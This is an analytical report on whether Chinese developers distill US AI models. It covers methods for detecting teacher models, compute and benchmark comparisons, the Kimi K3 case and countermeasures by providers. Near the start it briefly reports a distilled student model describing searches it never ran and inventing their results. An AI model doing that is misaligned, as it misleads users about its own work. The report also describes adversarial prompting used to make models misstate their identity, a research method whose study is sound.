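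Although all the examples were about mathematics, the student got better at planning and at noticing false assumptions. Its factual knowledge did not improve, and the result was similar for DeepSeek's R1 students. On some factual questions, it described searches it had not run and made up the results. The two planning scores are rough, because they come from three experts who graded answers to only 100 questions.

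The researchers also trained a separate mathematics model on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The paper gives no score for the model before distillation, so it's unclear how much of its ability came from o1.

Alibaba's cloud division used teachers more systematically. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DistilQwen2.5*, started with public and in-house sets of instructions and answers. For languages other than Chinese, they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write new instructions, answer them, rewrite existing examples, pick out the most useful ones and check the facts. Alibaba's own Qwen-max did the same for Chinese. They then fine-tuned four small Qwen2.5 models on the results:

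| Student's parameters | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.5 | 4.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 13.3 | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| 3 billion | 18.0 | 20.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | 34.8 | 81.5 | 83.4 |

The gain on IFEval, which tests instruction following, shrinks from 8.6 points for the smallest student to 1.9 for the largest. The AlpacaEval scores are less reliable, because a GPT-4 model does the grading and may favour students that write like GPT-4. The experiment doesn't separate the contribution of OpenAI's models from that of Qwen-max. The original data also included a version of Alpaca, a public dataset that Huang and colleagues describe as derived from GPT-3.5, so Alibaba was already using OpenAI text before it sent any requests to GPT-4.

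*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest paper, separates the teacher's contribution better. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan how several AI agents should work together on a programming problem. GPT-4o wrote a plan for each of 450 contest problems. Adding revised plans for failed attempts and plans for easier problems brought the dataset to 4,500 examples. The researchers fine-tuned the planner on these examples, then trained it further with RL.

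The complete system solved 58.8% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. With GPT-4o's examples but no RL, it solved 29.8%, and only 56.5% of its plans were valid. With RL but no examples, 15% of its plans were valid, and the researchers reported no score. The teacher's examples made the planner good enough for RL to work, and RL then nearly doubled the score. This fits Lambert's view that a teacher helps most when a developer is entering a new field.

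In these papers, researchers at a leading university and two large companies openly used OpenAI's models as teachers. The student models, none of which was a flagship, made useful but uneven gains.

### What developers say about their training data

Developers disclose much less about their best models. DeepSeek gave its fullest account in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that the pretraining data for V3, the base of R1, came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But it had noticed that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. In its published replies to the referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

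The dates support part of this account. DeepSeek collected V3's pretraining data up to July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, so the web could not have contained o1's answers. DeepSeek's RL run on a Qwen mathematics model that also predates o1 suggests that a model can learn to reason at length without o1's examples. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 without them, and the statement about web pages covers only pretraining.

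Other developers have said less. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*). In July 2026, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to the August AsiaOne story. Neither statement included a description of the training data that anyone could check.

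Huang and colleagues complained about this secrecy in 2024, when several groups were trying to reproduce o1. They scored seven attempts on a 100-point scale for how fully the developers had documented their data, methods and tests. DeepSeek's preview of R1 got 20 and Moonshot's k0-math got 16. The researchers gave their own work 79, although they wrote in a footnote that they would not fully disclose how they had distilled o1, because of OpenAI's terms of use.

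### AI text on the web

DeepSeek's explanation is hard to rule out. People post chatbot conversations, websites publish AI-written articles, and researchers release datasets of models' answers. A developer that collects web pages for pretraining will pick up some of this text, so its model's outputs can show traces of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models even if it has never sent a request to either company.

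If AI text made up just 0.1% of the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 (an assumed share), that would be 18 billion tokens, about four times as many as DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students. But scattered web text is probably much less useful per token than a carefully chosen dataset, and it contained few long reasoning traces before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 shows its full reasoning, which anyone can post online, so later web data could teach a model to reason at length without its developer intending it.

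Developers could try to filter out AI text, but this was difficult when they trained the models of 2024. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o was only 55% accurate at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The best models of late 2026 are about 94% accurate and hardly ever mistake human text for AI text. Using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for this task costs $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking 18 trillion tokens would cost nearly $500 million if each document had 1,000 tokens. Smaller classifiers would be cheaper but might miss more AI text.

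Every developer that trains on recent web pages benefits a little from the compute other companies used for their models. Since all developers can collect much the same pages, this benefit can't explain why one gets more from its compute than another at the same time, but it could make newer models look more efficient than older ones.

### Asking a model who made it

The simplest way to look for a teacher model is to ask a model who developed it, since a student trained on Claude's conversations may have learned to call itself Claude. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used adversarial prompts to get models to contradict their official identity. A version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max repeatedly claimed to be Claude, sometimes just after it had refused to play a role. By the paper's strict measure, 32% of Qwen-Max's responses were related to Claude.

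But Phi-4, which Microsoft openly trained on text from GPT-4o, did not get the highest score on the same test, so the amount of confusion is a poor guide to the amount of distillation. A developer can easily remove such traces by deleting examples that mention the teacher's name or by training the model to state its own name.

The test also points to distillation where it is unlikely. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one. The 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and Mistral in Paris. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models under adversarial questioning mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer, the companies whose names appear most often in text about AI.

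OpenAI's and Google's models can also misidentify themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. This is weak evidence that both companies distilled Claude. Four reasoning models, by contrast, correctly named their model family in 314 of 320 trials, but reasoning models may be better at identifying themselves, whatever their training data contained.

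### Looking for a teacher's style

A developer can change the name a model gives itself more easily than its style. But similar answers on their own are weak evidence of distillation, because all large language models resemble one another. *Forty Questions* (2026) draws on a survey that asked 105 models to name a colour, a fruit and so on, and found that their answers converged strongly. Each model still had its own pattern of preferences, and 40 one-word answers were enough to identify the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. This method can identify a model hidden behind an API, but not the model it was distilled from.

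*Who Taught You That?* (2025) tested whether a student model's grammar, such as the order in which it uses nouns, verbs and adjectives, can identify its teacher. Students kept some of their teachers' patterns, but identifying the teacher was still difficult. A standard text classifier scored only between 0.35 and 0.55 out of 1 on seven datasets.

Frontier models are much better judges of style. Desai and colleagues collected 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from each of 34 models and asked other models who had written them, without giving a list of possible answers. The three best judges, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for at least 97% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 12 to 35% of those from the other eight developers.

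All three judges wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They also wrongly attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and two MiniMax models to OpenAI's GPT.

However, a judge that doesn't recognise a new model may just name a familiar one. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude. The researchers examined the reasons the judges gave. For most Chinese models they mistook for Claude, the judges mentioned few features that distinguish Claude's writing. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 they noted Claude's dry wit, and some also mentioned its habits of returning to the opening at the end and putting spaces around dashes. They found these features far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of the writing found the same changes.

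Text from the web doesn't explain this well. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the last two releases before K3, to Moonshot. The web changes gradually and is available to every developer, so it is unlikely to make one company's model suddenly write like Claude. Moonshot probably trained K3 on a lot of text from Claude, though some of that text could have come from public datasets.

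The MiniMax results suggest that style can be a poor guide to whether a model was distilled. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found few or none of Claude's features in the MiniMax texts. If Anthropic is right, even a very large campaign aimed at programming and tool use may leave almost no trace in a model's stories and opinion pieces.

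### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The most accurate method so far needs an earlier version of the suspected student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask how much more probable a possible teacher's answers became between the earlier version and the later one. For each answer y to a question x, they calculate

score = loss of the earlier version on y − loss of the later version on y

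with loss measured as in the scaling laws above. The teacher with the highest average score is the most likely one.

In an invented example, the earlier version has a loss of 1.00 on teacher A's answers and 0.70 on teacher B's, while the later version has losses of 0.80 and 0.65. The loss fell by 0.20 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which points to A. The later version's loss is lower on B's answers, but they may just be easier to predict. Subtracting the later loss from the earlier one also removes the effect of any AI text that the earlier version had already learned from, although not of text that reached the web later.

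The researchers trained small students on answers from one of three open-weight teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the student's earlier version, the same probabilities identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from it.

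The method depends heavily on reasoning traces, though. When the researchers removed R1's traces and kept only its final answers, the method never identified R1. It would therefore work badly for the many accusations in which the teacher is a model like o1, whose original reasoning OpenAI did not show.

Identifying the most likely teacher among several candidates is also easier than deciding whether a model had a teacher at all. To decide that, the researchers required the top candidate to beat the next one by a minimum margin. When they set the margin using their own student models, accuracy was 85.5% on those students but 53.6% on the real models, barely better than guessing. After they reset it using other students of R1, accuracy on the real models rose to 92.9%, with no false positives.

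The method worked much worse for teachers that the researchers had not used to set the margin. Accuracy on those teachers' students fell to 60.5%, and when the researchers took the true teacher off the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. An investigator who suspects a closed model of being the teacher normally has no confirmed students of that model to use in setting the margin.

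*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences to their source by comparing their probabilities under the teacher and under the student before and after distillation. The method could distinguish the actual teacher, R1, from a false one only "to some extent".

### R1, QwQ and OpenAI's own model

Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on three cases without a known answer. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they used a preview from November 2024 as the earlier version. DeepSeek's R1, released between the preview and the final model, was clearly the most likely teacher. If that is right, the teacher was another Chinese model, and its licence allows distillation.

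For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Because o1 writes unusual characters more often than other models do, the researchers then compared R1's loss on o1's answers with and without those characters. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1, and 0.94 for R1. This could mean that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers, contrary to what it told the referees.

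But a gap 13 times larger than in models known to have been trained on o1's outputs is too large to accept uncritically. The earlier version was a much smaller DeepSeek model from 2024, which differs from R1 in many ways besides possible exposure to o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study. The paper presents the result as preliminary.

The last case shows how the method can go wrong. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had no suitable earlier version, so they used GPT-2 from 2019 instead. The method identified R1 and the QwQ preview as the most likely teachers. It's more plausible that all three models learned from o1, or from text descended from it, than that OpenAI distilled the two Chinese models. The researchers cite *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) for the point that today's models often build on one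 another in long chains, which makes it hard to tell a model's teacher from another student of the same teacher.

A teacher's owner can get clearer evidence by watermarking the teacher in advance, which means altering it to favour certain tokens in certain contexts so that its text carries a hidden pattern. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers did this to two teachers. The students picked up the pattern, and a detector found it in 79% and 81% of their texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unaltered teachers. However, Rawat and colleagues cite work showing that further training can often weaken or remove watermarks. A watermark also can't show whether a student got the text through an API or from the web.

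### How much a trace says about capability

A student model can show a clear trace of its teacher even if it gained little from it. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 32 examples from a teacher were enough for the method to identify it. After another student trained on 1,000 answers from Meta's Llama 3.3, its MATH-500 score rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%, but the method still identified Llama 3.3 with complete accuracy. Conversely, a teacher that only grades a student's attempts may improve it a great deal without passing on its style.

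The published papers and the traces together make it very likely that distillation from US models is common in China, and Musk's testimony suggests that American developers do it too. This evidence doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's or R1's ability came from a teacher model. The gains reported in the three Chinese papers were in research models, and in two of those papers an American model was not the only source of improvement.

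## What comparisons of compute and capability across developers show

If Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones but build models that are nearly as good, something besides their own compute must make up the difference. Distillation is an obvious candidate. Unlike access records and traces, comparisons between developers measure what the finished models can do. Their drawback is that developers also differ in many other ways.

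### Two gaps

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Alibaba is much larger than MiniMax or Zhipu, so the gap between the richest American and Chinese developers is probably smaller. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which suggests that a big difference in hardware remains.

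To measure the gap in capability, analysts often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

D is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and s determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together, so it can compare models that have taken different benchmarks. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 150 and a slope (s) of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 158 should score 69%, and one with an ECI of 163 should score 79%.

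American developers built every model that led the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months over that period, with an average of seven. The table shows the leading models on each side at three dates. The last pair of scores comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP.

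| Date | US model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 3.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The gap had been about 26 points in September 2023, so most of the catching up happened before 2025. The gap then widened during 2025, although US agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models at some point that year. This suggests that distillation was not the main cause of Chinese progress, but the evidence is weak because the gap might have widened even more without distillation.

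By December 2026, the gap may have been smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is very unlikely to be short of compute.

Rapid growth in compute and better methods can partly explain why a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute is only seven months behind in capability. Suppose that developers on both sides use four times as much compute each year and that better methods make each operation three times as productive. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the developer with less compute would be about 11 months behind without outside help. A seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute, so a factor of 2.3 remains unexplained. If effective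 compute grew only sixfold a year, the expected lag would be 15 months and the unexplained factor would be 3.5.

### Which savings help the developer with less compute

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up for it by being more efficient. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at tenfold, so the essay considers whether each of three ways to save compute gives a bigger benefit to developers with less of it.

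Inventing better methods probably doesn't explain why some developers' models are more capable than their compute would predict. A shortage of compute does push developers to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced well-known innovations. But frontier companies use most of their compute for experiments, and developers with less compute can run fewer of them. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. Frontier companies can hire better researchers too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for local prices. Many of the biggest advances, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

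Copying other developers' methods is more promising. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that R1 took a tenth as much compute as o1. But even a company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. Richer developers can also copy other companies' methods, especially when Chinese companies publish their models.

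Epoch AI may underrate this route. A follower has more to copy than a leader, and knowing that an approach works is valuable in itself. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a repeated cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out how. It finds that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model has halved with each generation. Rivals of the leading company often catch up quickly anyway. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

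Distillation is the route that most clearly favours developers with less compute, since the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. One essay estimates from Olmo 3, OpenAI's mini models and models distilled from R1 that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to catch up. Small student models are limited, the benchmarks are narrow, and frontier companies can keep their best models to themselves. A developer also still needs large-scale RL to make a model reason well in many settings.

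Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation narrowed the gap threefold, the developer with less compute would still be at a disadvantage of 3.3 to one. A threefold reduction agrees fairly well with the unexplained factor of 2.3 to 3.5 calculated above, but this shows only that the effect of distillation could be large enough to account for the difference.

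### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which some people believe was K3's teacher. The short gap does not by itself show that Moonshot almost reproduced the best public American model in five weeks.

The ECI suggests a longer gap. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points take a little over four months, so American models would have reached K3's level about four months before Fable 5 and five and a half months before K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reached a similar result from early scores of 155.5 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5. Comparing K3 with the two American models on either side of it gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and trend lines for the two countries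 gave 6.1 months.

Fable 5 also came too late for K3's pretraining. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to a comment on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On Kimi K3*, uses 104 billion of them for each token. Assuming Moonshot pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, that took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size normally takes months, so Moonshot must have begun well before it could have obtained Fable 5's answers.

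Post-training could fit in the time available. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba's campaign, 640,000 exchanges a day, two weeks would yield about 9 million exchanges. If each contained 1,000 useful tokens, Moonshot would have 9 billion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for the models it distilled from R1. Training K3 on them once would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly four hours on 1,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. That would leave three weeks for cleaning the data, further RL and testing.

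Moonshot could have used Fable 5 late in K3's development, but it would have had to work fast. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late for that. Older Claude models fit the timeline more easily, because US agencies say Moonshot had been distilling American models since at least mid-2025. The traces of Claude's style in K3's writing don't show which Claude model they came from.

### What harder and broader tests show

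Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or very difficult mathematics.

Other organisations' tests give a more mixed picture:

| Test | Kimi K3 | US comparison |
|---|---|---|
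| Code Arena: Frontend (people choose the better web page) | 1,679 | Fable 5, 1,631 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 1,543 | Fable 5, 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | best models, close to 90% |

The first and last rows come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The first two rows use Elo, a rating system from chess. If AA-Briefcase uses the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with K3.

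AA-Briefcase is the best evidence that K3's ability isn't just the result of training for known tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the benchmark's tasks, which involve producing spreadsheets, presentations and designs from thousands of input files, are all private. Moonshot therefore couldn't have trained K3 on them, though it may have used similar work. K3 scored 727 points higher than Kimi K2.6 and beat every model except Fable 5.

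However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot also ran its own benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Part of K3's score therefore comes from the compute used to answer, which comparisons of training compute leave out.

K3's results on FrontierMath were much weaker. It was less than half as accurate as the best American models on the hardest problems, and scaling01 reports that it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A single average such as the ECI hides this unevenness. One would expect such unevenness if K3 had learned programming and office work from a stronger model, but also if its developer had concentrated its own RL on those skills.

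Tasks that the teacher refuses could help separate the two. Fable 5 declines many requests about cybersecurity, so a model that depended on it should be weaker there. One private test put K3 a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, about level with GPT-5.5. scaling01 sees a similar weakness in Z.AI's GLM-5.2. It only matched Claude Opus 4.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, although the programming scores Z.AI reported for it were close to those of Opus 4.8. But a company that left cybersecurity out of its training data would get the same result.

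The evidence from biology points the other way. Fable 5 refused most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, yet K3 did better on the test than Opus and GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz. K3 can't have learned to answer the questions Fable 5 refused by copying its answers to them. It could have learned general habits of careful analysis from Fable 5's other answers, or learned from a different teacher model.

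### How much of K3 needs explaining

K3 was also a much larger model than its predecessors. The 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated above is about 4.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, released eight months earlier. With that much more compute, Moonshot should have produced a considerably better model even without a teacher. Mowshowitz isn't sure that K3's practical ability differs much from what one would have expected of a 2.8-trillion-parameter Moonshot model.

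K3's preliminary ECI score was also exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If access to Fable 5 had given Moonshot a sudden advantage, K3 should have been above the line. But the line itself may reflect years of earlier distillation, so K3's position on it doesn't show that distillation contributed little overall.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pretraining was about halfway between that of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. Mowshowitz, who cites this estimate, guesses that the model as a whole is six months behind. If both are right, post-training narrowed the gap by about two months, and distillation can account for only part of that. Both estimates are informal and have wide margins of error, but splitting the gap by training stage is sensible because the alleged distillation mostly concerns post-training.

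### The dispute over distillation's share

US agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. K3's release increased the pressure to act on such claims. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

The best case for this side combines several kinds of evidence. The alleged campaigns concentrated on programming and tool use, where Chinese models are now strongest. K3 writes like Claude in ways that earlier Kimi models did not. scaling01 found that Chinese developers, despite having less compute, had progressed faster than American ones since August to October 2025 on an Artificial Analysis index of mostly practical benchmarks. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten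 Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved, which suggests that Z.AI needed distillation.

The faster progress is less impressive than it looks because it doesn't appear on the ECI, where scaling01's trend lines never cross. Scaling01 also admits to looking at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, whose results may be partly due to luck.

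Moonshot denies having built K3 by distillation, and some Americans with no obvious reason to defend it think distillation explains only part of its success. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies making the accusations. Mowshowitz himself thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable 5 in particular, but that this far from fully explains K3's performance. Lambert, too, gives more credit to Chinese developers' skill at RL.

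Lambert's and Ball's case depends on there being other good explanations, and there are several.

**Algorithms and engineering.** Moonshot's K3 uses about a twenty-seventh of its parameters for each token. A comment on *On Kimi K3* estimates that a design this sparse makes training compute about six times as effective. American models are also sparse, though the commenter guesses they are less so, which would make Moonshot's relative advantage smaller than sixfold. Z.AI similarly claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

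American developers buy large amounts of expert-written training data from specialist companies, an industry China largely lacks. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek also have no parent company with years of data from shops, videos or phones. For them, a teacher model's answers may replace data they would otherwise have to buy. This would mostly save money and time, so converting the whole saving into compute would be a mistake. But Alibaba has plenty of its own data, and Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign to it.

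Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks. They can also rent chips in other countries. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to compute abroad. That forecast comes from unnamed sources, but it suggests that a lot of Moonshot's compute is outside China. An analyst who counted only chips inside the country would mistake the extra hardware for unusual efficiency.

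Moonshot may have trained K3 on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. K3's weak result in hard mathematics suggests that this explains part of its benchmark scores, but its strong result on private office tasks limits how much it can explain.

Comparing public models makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are, because they seem to release models sooner after finishing them. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April and didn't release the similar Fable 5 until June. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online exchange about an earlier Kimi model, one writer uses release dates to calculate a gap of less than two months, and another raises it to about six months after allowing for the difference in release delays.

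Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, sort the sources of Chinese capability by where they come from:

| Homegrown | Derived from the United States |
|---|---|
| Domestic compute | Smuggled compute |
| Domestic talent | Espionage and researchers returning from the US |
| Domestic data | Distillation and purchased RL environments (simulated tasks for training) |
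| | Work done with the help of US models |

Separating progress based on copying from homegrown progress helps the researchers predict what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Progress based on copying should slow along with the frontier, while homegrown progress would continue. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and governments and companies could do something about it. That is a reason to give it priority in policy even if it accounts for a modest share of the total.

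The last entry is easily confused with distillation. An engineer at Moonshot who uses Claude to write training software benefits from the compute that went into Claude, but Moonshot does not train K3 on that software. Stopping distillation would not remove this benefit unless the engineer also lost access to Claude.

### Borrowing in both directions

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are also now launching products based on Chinese open-weight models.

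A developer that starts from published weights benefits from all the compute used to train them, which is more than a customer can get by collecting a model's answers. If an American company spends 10²³ FLOP adapting a Chinese model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its own compute is about 1% of the total behind its product. The other 99% counts toward China's total, not America's. If the Chinese model had been trained on Claude's answers, some of the product's capability would have passed from the United States to China and back.

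American developers' use of Chinese models doesn't cancel out the effect of distillation on comparisons at the frontier, because the best American models are ahead of any Chinese model they could build on. But the compute a Chinese developer used could explain why an American model is unusually efficient.

### Why the residual is not distillation's share

An analyst could try to measure distillation by predicting each model's capability from its developer's own compute and looking at what is left over, which statisticians call the residual. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 show the problem with this:

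| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | April | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 |
| The same model, updated for reasoning | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

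GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only five points higher, so Moonshot's model appears to be much more capable than its compute predicts. xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored slightly lower. For distillation to explain that whole difference, it would have to improve capability far more than any experiment suggests. It is much more likely that xAI used its compute poorly or that R1 gained a lot from learning to reason.

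Comparing Alibaba's two Qwen3 models gives even more reason for caution. The July version scored about six points higher than the April version with the same estimated training compute, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and K3. Something in the later training produced that gain, possibly RL, better data, a teacher model or all three. US agencies date Alibaba's alleged distillation to late 2025, after this improvement.

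American models may also have been distilled from stronger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as R1 with slightly more compute, but OpenAI had stronger models that could have served as its teacher. A trend line fitted to such models already includes some gains from distillation, so a Chinese model could gain as much from a teacher and still fall on the line.

To see how much depends on the other explanations, take the factor of 2.3 that remained after a seven-month lag. If the factors simply multiply, then

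2.3 = distillation × methods × uncounted chips × benchmark tuning

with each term measured relative to American developers. If distillation is the only difference, it is worth 2.3. Suppose instead that uncounted chips add half as much compute again and benchmark tuning is worth a factor of 1.2. Distillation is then worth 2.3 / (1.5 × 1.2), or about 1.3. If there are no uncounted chips or tuning but Chinese methods are only 70% as efficient as American ones, it is worth 3.3. The residual therefore doesn't even set an upper limit.

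The factors probably don't simply multiply either. A teacher's examples can make RL work on tasks where it would otherwise fail, as they did for AgentConductor's planner, so part of the gain depends on having both. SCSP, which is very concerned about distillation, accepts that benchmark data alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. Short of a controlled experiment, the best test would be to see what happens when a developer loses access to its teacher but keeps everything else.

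## What providers and governments have done to close the channel

In 2026, American companies and officials tried to cut off Chinese developers' access to teacher models. The companies closed accounts and hid the reasoning traces that student models learn most from, while Congress considered new laws. If a developer lost its teacher but kept its chips, staff and methods, the capability of its next model would show how much the teacher had contributed.

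### Contracts and the law behind them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. These bans are aimed at competition rather than distillation itself. OpenAI offers distillation as a service within its own API, as Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling*.

A provider that catches a customer breaking these terms can close the account. Suing a foreign developer is much harder. The provider would have to prove who controlled the accounts, which model was trained on the outputs and how much money it lost as a result. It would then have to collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

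Copyright is of little help to providers in preventing distillation. US law protects only works with a human author, so an answer that a model wrote on its own generally has no copyright. If any rights exist, the providers' terms normally give them to the customer.

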